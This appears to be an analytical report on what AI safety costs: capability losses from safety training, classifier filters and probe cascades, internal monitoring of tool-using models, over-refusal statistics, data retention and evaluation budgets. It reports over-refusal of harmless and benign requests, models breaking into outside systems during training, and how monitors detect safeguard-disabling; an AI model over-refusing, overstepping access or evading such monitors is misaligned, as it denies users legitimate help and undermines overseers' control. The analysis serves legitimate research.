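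Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The average score on five mathematics, coding and knowledge tests rose by 1.5 points in the smallest model, fell by 0.7 in the middle one and rose by 0.5 in the largest. The share of safe responses to disguised harmful requests rose from 53–56% to at least 98%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward for safety reduced capability by 3.8 points.

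Some losses are larger than the averages suggest. After safety training, the same 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and small gains on other tests made up for less than half of that loss. The model also wrongly refused 48% of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, up from 5% before safety training, a change that reasoning scores don't measure. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced wrongful refusals to 22%, but average safety on two benchmarks fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

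Without the projection, the model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, so most of the improvement over copying refusals seems to come from reinforcement learning and the mixed training data.

The researchers also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 1,024 chips. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That is encouraging for large models, but MMLU doesn't test long reasoning, the ability most at risk in the earlier experiments.

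### Limiting how the weights change

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the scale of the addition. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, training with r = 1 adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used this method with the DirectRefusal examples that had done so much damage under full training. Three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters became as safe as they did under full training, while their reasoning stayed close to its original level, and an r of 1 was enough to achieve this. Full training of the largest model had changed most layers in dozens of independent directions, far more than refusal seems to need.

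Their theory also predicts when LoRA should fail. In a simplified linear model, damage to an existing skill grows as the rank r exceeds what the new task needs, and shrinks as the existing skill becomes more complex. LoRA is therefore well suited to adding simple refusals to a model that does complicated reasoning. Restrictions that require finer judgment, such as separating a security engineer's question from an attacker's, may need a larger r and do more harm. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test deliberate attempts to get around the refusals.

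They also tested a small model that follows instructions but doesn't reason at length, and LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off for it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), however, presents LoRA as a safety patch that preserves the performance of instruction-tuned models. For reasoning models, Xie and colleagues got an especially good result by combining LoRA with rewritten examples. s1.1-7B reached a safety score of 98.7%, and its reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly higher than before any safety training.

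An even simpler method is to average the weights from before and after post-training, using (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after with λ between 0 and 1. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) applies this method to several open model families, mostly using a close variant of the formula. Post-training had lowered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's score on MMLU-Pro from 42.4% to 39.8%. The best average scored more than four percentage points above the post-trained model, which also put it above the model from before post-training. The 27-billion-parameter model gained by a similar amount, while the smallest models gained little.

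Averaging also restored calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Post-training had raised average confidence on difficult science questions from around 40% to over 90% without a comparable gain in accuracy. Such overconfidence makes a model less useful to anyone who needs to know when to check its answers, even though its accuracy score barely changes. But toxic output increased as the average moved towards the original weights.

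Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on the same model in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They used 10,000 examples for safety training, first for imitation and then for learning preferences between answers. Their own method uses 100 to 200 examples per general skill to estimate the directions that matter for that skill, then removes those directions from each safety update. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead derives the protected directions from the model's internal representations of general text.

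| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Safety (StrongREJECT) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Misleading text (AdvGLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| Safety training alone | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| With averaged weights | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 72.3 |
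| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

*Percentages; higher is better in every column.*

Projection did best here, but it still lowered scores by about three points on MMLU and five on AdvGLUE. Averaging recovered capability partly by losing 22 points of the 51-point safety gain. LoRA did badly, which is consistent with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's warning about models of this type.

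Projection looks better on the paper's summary measure than on these scores. The measure averages percentage changes across ten benchmarks, and projection raises it from 34.0% to 42.7%. Most of that increase comes from a test of short factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, still below the original 3.3%.

Projection also lengthened training, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes in a simpler experiment with imitation training alone. Training with general data mixed in took over four hours.

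### AI agents that search for methods

Finding the right combination of data, rewards and settings takes many trials. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 Anthropic study, gave that work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents targeted ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. (A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Prompt injection hides instructions in data that the model processes.)

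For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their scores. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. A hidden benchmark then tested whether the improvement extended beyond the tests they had optimized for. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method scored better on that benchmark than the untrained model.

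To check for lost capability, the researchers tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the original model's interval. This rules out a collapse in the scores, but each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model's score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points and the method would still pass.

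Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points with five of them. Each drop on its own could be chance. If the results were independent and rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The results weren't independent, because the tests reused the same questions and some of the same models, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Knowledge scores held steady or rose with eight of the methods, and mathematics scores held steady or rose with seven. Mathematics scores fell by ten points with the method against reward hacking.

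The method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger than the one the agents had trained. The gains for the other failures also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size. A developer could therefore save money by searching for better training methods on a small model and training the large one only once. However, even the larger models in this test were small by frontier standards.

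The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing results, and their winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

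An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the training chips. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The search for a training method may soon be a minor expense, at least for failures with good tests.

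### The case for a negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay for alignment researchers, argues that some techniques make a model more capable by making it better aligned. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues, who found that RLHF made large models more capable but models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable.

The essay's other main evidence is that leading developers all adopted RLHF, including some that showed little concern about catastrophic risk, because it made their models better at tasks and conversation. On this view, safety work spreads fastest when companies that skip it fall behind their competitors.

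One commenter replied that RLHF trains on raters' preferences for both helpful and harmless answers, and that the preference for helpfulness can explain the commercial success by itself. If a developer told its raters to ignore harm, the model would probably lose nothing that customers value, and it would stop refusing some of their requests. The essay's authors answered that the difference between GPT-4 and its raw pretrained version goes far beyond refusals. That is true, but a competitor looking for an advantage would keep RLHF and drop only the restrictions, so the success of RLHF is weak evidence of what those restrictions cost.

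Another commenter pointed out that alignment work still has a cost, even when it improves the model, if the developer could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. A reputation for safety could earn back some of this cost, but that commercial benefit is separate from any change in capability.

Some newer evidence shows alignment and capability improving together. In experiments for OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini (a small reasoning model) mainly on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The model's scores rose on nearly all of their chat-based alignment tests as this training went on.

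The same experiments included an alignment method that did not measurably reduce capability. Before the reasoning training, one version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behave well. It matched the other versions on science and programming tests, but it was no better aligned when working as an agent.

There are also reasons to expect costs to grow with capability. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took about half an hour. Some failures in more capable models may appear only during days of autonomous work, so a single trial could take far longer. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Refusals also sacrifice more usefulness as models improve. Declining a chemistry question loses little if the model would have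 answered badly, but much more if it could have done a chemist's job. However, the gains from averaging weights grew with model size, as did the benefits of RLHF that Bai and colleagues found.

### The size of the loss with current methods

For open reasoning models, the best current methods reduce the average loss on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests to between zero and about two points. This estimate comes mainly from *SAVeR²* and the LoRA experiments. Rewriting the examples without limiting the weight changes still leaves a loss of eight or nine points. Scores on individual skills can fall much more than the average, as with the six-point fall in programming and the drops of around ten points in instruction following.

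Wrongful refusals are probably the larger loss for customers. The rise from 5% to 22% was on prompts designed to look suspicious. Most ordinary requests look nothing like those prompts, so a model wouldn't necessarily refuse 22% of them. The rise could still matter a great deal to a customer in medicine or computer security.

Extra training compute looks easier to bear. If a safety stage used 2% of a model's total training compute, the 61% increase in training time that Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured would add about 1.2% to the total.

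Frontier developers' losses could be smaller than these, because they can tune the whole post-training process, or larger, because they face more determined attackers. A working estimate is that a well-trained frontier model loses at most a few points on general benchmarks and more in subjects where the developer restricts help.

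## What filters and monitoring cost to run

Determined attackers can find gaps in a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training stopped only 14% of a large set of jailbreaks. With filters added, the system stopped 95%. Developers therefore run filters on customer traffic, and some now also monitor the models they use internally.

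### Filters on customer traffic

These filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories. An input classifier checks the customer's request and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier runs while the main model is writing. After each token, it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can still see text as the model produces it, which matters for chat and coding.

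Anthropic made both classifiers by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the one they guarded, to recognise material on chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead at 23.7% by applying estimated costs per token to a random sample of requests to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, rather than by measuring it on running hardware. The estimate assumes an efficient implementation that reuses text it has already processed, so a less efficient one would cost more.

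The refusal rate was also 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be much larger or smaller.

A developer can largely choose its refusal rate by moving the threshold. An early prototype, tuned to stop as many attacks as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the later version, the researchers limited added refusals in several test sets and picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The refusal rate also depends on the range of forbidden subjects. When the researchers applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic.

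### Why screening with a cheap detector lowers the bill

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that used much less compute. The researchers first built a single "exchange classifier" that evaluated each answer together with the request that prompted it. This made the filter harder to evade but used 50% more compute than the previous generation. They then reduced compute use by running a lightweight detector on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

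Suppose the detector costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive classifier costs c₂, and the detector passes on a fraction p of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is then

c₁ + p·c₂.

The detector can be imprecise because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the first version, the detector was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the main classifier, and it passed roughly 10% of traffic on to that classifier. The average cost was therefore about 33% plus 10%, or 43%, of the cost of running the main classifier on everything. The detector accounted for 77% of that average, so any large further saving had to come from a cheaper detector.

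The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which takes the internal numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results into a harmfulness score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With c₁ close to zero and p at 5.5%, the average cost falls to about 0.055c₂, roughly an eighth of the first version's cost, which matches the reduction the paper reports.

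| Filter system | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

*Figures from Cunningham and colleagues.*

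The savings did not weaken the filter. Testers who tried to break each system found serious vulnerabilities least often in the one that used the least compute. Some of the savings were unrelated to screening. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, and a newer classifier with a more efficient implementation would have cut it threefold by itself.

The paper gives the new system's compute only relative to older filters. The often-quoted overhead of about 1% comes from Anthropic's accompanying post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and applies to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This figure is plausible, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. But the 23.7% and 1% overheads are for different guarded models, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of an expensive model than a cheap one. A developer whose customers mostly use small models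 would pay more than 1%.

The post also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that comparison is too generous. In the paper's table, the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the filter scored in the background. It includes any harmful requests that the filter flagged correctly, so the filter's rate of wrongful refusals was at most 0.05%.

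The two generations differ greatly in dollar cost. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. An extra 23.7% would be about $570 million, or 3.5% of the company's revenue for the period, while an extra 1% would be $24 million, or 0.15%. These sums show only the scale, because the $2.4 billion presumably already includes the cost of the filters Anthropic was running.

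Other developers use the same approach. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier, which costs more to run, examines the conversations that do. A filter against several kinds of misuse would need more detectors and send more conversations to the second stage, so it would probably have more overhead than a filter for weapons alone.

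### Monitoring models inside the company

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks that involve running code and using other software, and a capable model may break into systems it was not meant to access. OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

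OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) estimates that the required monitoring uses additional compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model then unreleased, it covers all inference with tools, including ordinary internal use. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest.

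This system also starts with cheap detectors. They check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more thorough and expensive than the last. The investigators examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the full course of the task for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to disable safeguards.

That reading probably explains why the overhead is so much higher than for Anthropic's customer filter. A task that runs for hours leaves a long record, and an investigator may have to read all of it to tell an ordinary error from an intrusion. If investigators used as much compute to read a record as the model used to produce it, and the detectors used almost none, a 20% overhead would mean escalating a fifth of all monitored work. OpenAI reports that the overhead varies substantially across training and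 evaluation workloads, so the 20% average may not fit a given project.

The 20% does not include the time staff spend responding to alerts or any delay to the work they pause. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to pause the work.

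An OpenAI spokesperson said the company treats the monitoring as an internal research cost and will not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring still means lower profits for OpenAI's investors or fewer chips for its researchers' experiments.

### Why 20% is not a fifth of the company's compute

The 20% estimate applies only to monitored inference. It excludes pretraining, customer traffic outside the requirement, and the part of reinforcement learning that updates the model's weights. Some readers took it to mean that OpenAI devotes a fifth of its chips to monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, for example, describes "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to the task.

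Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, and 30 of them go to monitored inference. Monitoring adds 20% to those 30 units, or 6 units, so the company's total compute rises by 6%. Monitoring then uses 6 of 106 units, or 5.7% of the new total.

A company that cannot get 6 more units has to cut some of its work. If it spreads the cut evenly, all its work shrinks by 5.7%. If it cuts only the monitored projects, their 30 units will be split into 25 for work and 5 for monitoring, so the work on those projects shrinks by a sixth.

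| Monitored inference, as a share of all compute | Compute added by monitoring | Cut in all work if total compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 12% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

*Calculated from a 20% overhead.*

If 30% of research compute were monitored inference and the stock of chips were fixed, research would lose about 10 days of progress a year, under Gan's assumption that its pace depends on the square root of compute. The 30% is only an example, because OpenAI did not disclose its share, according to The Next Web. The share will tend to rise as more models pass the capability level at which monitoring is required, unless OpenAI reduces the compute that monitoring uses, as Anthropic did with its filters.

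### How researchers measure wrongful refusals

A wrongful refusal uses almost none of the developer's compute. It harms the customer first, and the developer loses money only if the customer then buys less.

Researchers measure wrongful refusals by giving a model harmless requests and counting how many it declines. Counting takes some care because a model can refuse by apologizing, lecturing, giving a vague partial answer or returning nothing. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selectively, uses a small classifier to catch standard refusals, then has a language model label every remaining response as answered or refused.

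Counting refusals is easier than finding the reasons for them, but the reasons matter because safety measures aren't responsible when a model declines a task it is unable to do. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) presents a classifier that sorts refusals by type for about half a cent per thousand, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. Its agreement with the majority of human labellers was only about 52%, and the best language model did no better.

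Measured rates vary widely with the task. The filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but specialists can face rates hundreds of times higher. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models declined to give a verdict when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Refused, toxin sequences | Refused, benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
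| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 refused toxins at similar rates, with overlapping confidence intervals, but Sonnet 5 refused benign sequences almost six times as often. A model that better distinguishes toxins from benign sequences can therefore be about as strict with far fewer wrongful refusals.

The rate was even higher for content moderation. In preliminary tests for *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of posts that may break a platform's rules, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B failed to respond to over 90% of items. Most failures by the gpt-oss models were empty replies, which a search for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss. Some of the empty replies could be technical faults. Even so, a company could not have used the model for the legitimate purpose of removing abusive posts.

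Developers can soften a refusal by passing the request to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. Requests in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Dataconomy. That is up to a hundred times the filter's 0.05%, but a session can contain many requests, the restrictions cover more subjects, and some of the rerouted requests really are dangerous. The customer also still gets an answer, although a worse one than they may be paying for.

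Refusal statistics can easily omit such substitutions, and users can't count losses they don't notice. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its approach after being criticized for quietly downgrading certain requests.

### From refusals to lost sales

A developer could estimate the sales it loses to wrongful refusals with a simple formula:

lost sales = R × (q × u + h).

R is revenue, q is the share of revenue from requests the system wrongly refuses, and u is the share of those requests that customers don't get answered by rephrasing or by using another of the company's models. Refusals also lead some customers to leave or never sign up, and h is the share of revenue lost as a result.

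Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If none of the refused requests later succeeded, the direct loss for the quarter would be $8.5 million at a q of 0.05% and about $65 million at 0.38%. Actual direct losses are probably lower, because subscribers pay a fixed price whether or not a request succeeds.

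Departures could easily cost more. Suppose customers in biology and chemistry provide 2% of revenue and one-tenth of them leave because of refusals. Then h is 0.2%, and the company loses $34 million a quarter, four times the direct loss at 0.05%. The 2% and one-tenth figures are invented for the example, and a developer would need its own sales records to replace them.

No developer appears to have published this calculation. It is difficult partly because developers can't easily find out what customers would have done without the refusals. A customer who leaves may also have disliked the price or preferred a rival's model. The cleanest test would remove the filter for a random group of customers and compare their spending with everyone else's over the following months, but that would expose the public to the misuse the filter is meant to prevent. A safer test would randomly vary the threshold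 only for well-vetted customers, though they may not behave like other customers. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, most customers would notice no difference, so the test would need a very large group or a focus on the few fields where refusals are common. Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish, since rivals could learn from the result which customers are unhappy.

The closest public figure is the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from customers it flagged for violating its usage policies or commercial terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports the company's warning that tighter enforcement could slow its growth. At third-quarter revenue, 5% to 7% would be about $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter. Enforcement against these customers could cost at most that much. The part due to safety may be much smaller, because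 commercial violations need not involve any danger and a customer who receives a warning may comply and keep paying.

### Data retention and the customers it put off

Many businesses buy AI services on terms called zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store their requests or the model's answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required even these customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's S-1 discusses data-retention problems with Fable, and he lists them among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter.

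The rule was a safety measure. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers can split their work across many sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it cannot connect the pieces. Anthropic also says that it did not introduce the rule to gather training data and that it never trains on business customers' data without permission.

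In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it. OpenAI instead kept zero retention for approved business customers and previewed a system that would look for patterns of misuse without giving OpenAI access to the underlying conversations.

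The retention rule drove customers away from Fable 5, but nobody has published how many. Anthropic acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Some of the businesses that declined may have used an older Claude model, in which case Anthropic lost only part of the revenue from them.

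Company revenue cannot show how much the retention rule cost either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45% over the previous quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If the rule had reduced that growth by one percentage point, it would have cost about $116 million in the quarter. But several other things could have affected growth at the same time. Mowshowitz mentions dissatisfaction with other Claude models, a strong competitor in Astra and possible seasonal effects. EconoTimes reports that new prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest AI buyers peaked in July in a sample of more than 85,000 US businesses.

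Anthropic's response is better evidence that the cost was serious. By early September, it had worked with more than 100 customers to design a replacement that lets businesses store the 30 days of data in cloud accounts they control. Anthropic's software still scans the data for misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 23, business customers could keep their data on their own servers.

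The new design moves some of the cost to customers. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and transfers, and they supply the staff who investigate warnings. Until the replacement was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so it did not have the records from them that it considered necessary for detecting attacks spread over many sessions.

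## What evaluation, red teaming and outside audits cost

Besides running filters and monitors, developers assess each major model before release and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example of what this work now involves. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers.

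| Part of the assessment | Pages | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks (weapons, automated AI research) | 31 | Human-run and automated tests, outside testing |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Attack benchmarks, attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Harmful requests, wellbeing and bias | 18 | Single questions and longer conversations |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 13 | Simulated tasks, external red teaming |
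| Alignment | 49 | Automated audits, monitoring of internal use, review of training data, study of the model's internals |
| Model welfare (the model's own possible interests) | 27 | Interviews with the model, tests of its preferences |
| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmarks in coding, science and office work |

*Page counts calculated from the card's contents list.*

Anthropic would run most of the capability tests anyway, because customers want the scores. The first five rows, which total 125 pages, cover work that is closer to safety assurance. Anthropic did most of this work in-house, with help from crowd workers and external evaluators. It also tested several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and paid part of the testing cost again for each extra version.

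Much of the package carries over from one model to the next. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Anthropic's November card has largely the same sections. Developers also set much of the schedule themselves. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by March 2025, and that nine of those policies specified when or how often to evaluate models.

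### Running automated tests

The main running cost of an automated test is the tokens the model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a test has 1,000 questions and the model writes 10,000 tokens for each, the 10 million output tokens cost $400.

Tests of agents cost far more, because an agent works in steps and normally rereads the record of its work at each one. If every step adds *a* tokens to the record, an agent that takes *n* steps reads

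a · n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, it reads about 5 million tokens, for $40. If it wrote half of the record itself, the output adds $2. A benchmark with 200 tasks and five attempts at each would then cost about $42,000, a hundred times as much as the question set. Discounts for rereading stored text would lower that figure.

Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for its assessment of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Running that many would cost about $85,000 if all were question sets and $8.9 million if all were agent tests of the size described above. Many of the 212 probably measure ordinary capability, so the count is only a proxy for the number of safety tests.

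List prices also overstate what Anthropic pays. The company earns almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spends on serving, so its cash cost is probably about a seventh of the list price. When chips are scarce, though, the list price is the better measure.

### Paying people to set the standard and to attack

A score on an agent test means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. Evaluators therefore pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks, and they record how long each attempt takes and how often people succeed. The cost of this human baseline is the number of tasks multiplied by the people per task, the hours per attempt and the hourly rate. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for an AI researcher, having three people attempt each of 100 eight-hour tasks would cost $360,000. If each task took a 40-hour week, the total would be $1.8 million. A developer can reuse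 a baseline for later models until the tasks become too easy for them.

Developers can pay red teamers by the hour or offer a bounty, which is paid only for a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues used bounties of up to $15,000 to test an early version of Anthropic's filters. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filter on most forbidden questions. At $150 an hour, 3,000 hours of work would have cost $450,000. Bounties cost the developer little when the safeguard holds, because testers bear much of the risk of wasted work. But they attract people who expect to win, so a developer that wants steady coverage of a dull subject will probably have to pay by the hour.

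### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Question sets measure what a model knows, but testing whether it helps an untrained person do laboratory work requires people in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for a randomized trial. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

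The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours. The trial required an equipped laboratory, ethics approval, safety training and devices that blocked AI tools for the internet group. Staff scored the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus, but the paper does not give the amounts. At an assumed $25 an hour, the hourly pay would total about $570,000.

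The whole trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR (2026). One of METR's researchers helped lead the trial. Four people worked on it for more than a year. METR estimates that two leading biology question sets cost $0.4 million (the Virology Capabilities Test) and $2.9 million (LAB-Bench).

Human trials cost far more than question sets when a developer tests its next model, but these figures do not show such a gap in the initial outlay. Running a finished question set again may cost a few hundred dollars, while repeating the trial takes new participants, because the old ones have learned the tasks, and another eight weeks of laboratory time.

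METR replies that most benchmarks become too easy for new models within months, which narrows the gap between the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials. It adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward. METR is right about access, but measuring each model's effect separately would require enough participants for each model.

The trial's results show why sample size matters. Only 5.2% of the group with AI models completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. Hong and colleagues had chosen the sample size expecting rates of about 40% and 19%. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling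 from 6.6%, a new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group. At $12,400 per participant, it would cost about $6.2 million, or less if the fixed costs didn't grow.

A trial of this length also cannot fit between the end of training and a release. METR notes that developers typically have days or a few weeks then, and that four new frontier models launched while the trial ran. It proposes trials about twice a year, alongside cheaper tests for each model. Developers could share the expense, as they partly did here. *Latest from the FMF* describes a wet-lab study of this kind funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by leading developers, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues also thank the Packard Foundation for a grant.

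Cheaper substitutes give weaker evidence. Anthropic's September card includes a test, with simulated people as targets, of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets weren't human and the test seemed too easy for the model.

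### What outside assessors do, and who pays them

METR's 2026 assessments of Anthropic range from two weeks of testing to a review of extensive internal data. For Mythos 5.1, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and had, besides the 212 scores, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of API access, which lets outside software send requests to the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, METR (2026) used five tasks and again had ten business days and received no fee. METR has not stated how many people took part, but five people working full time for ten days at $150 an hour would cost it $60,000.

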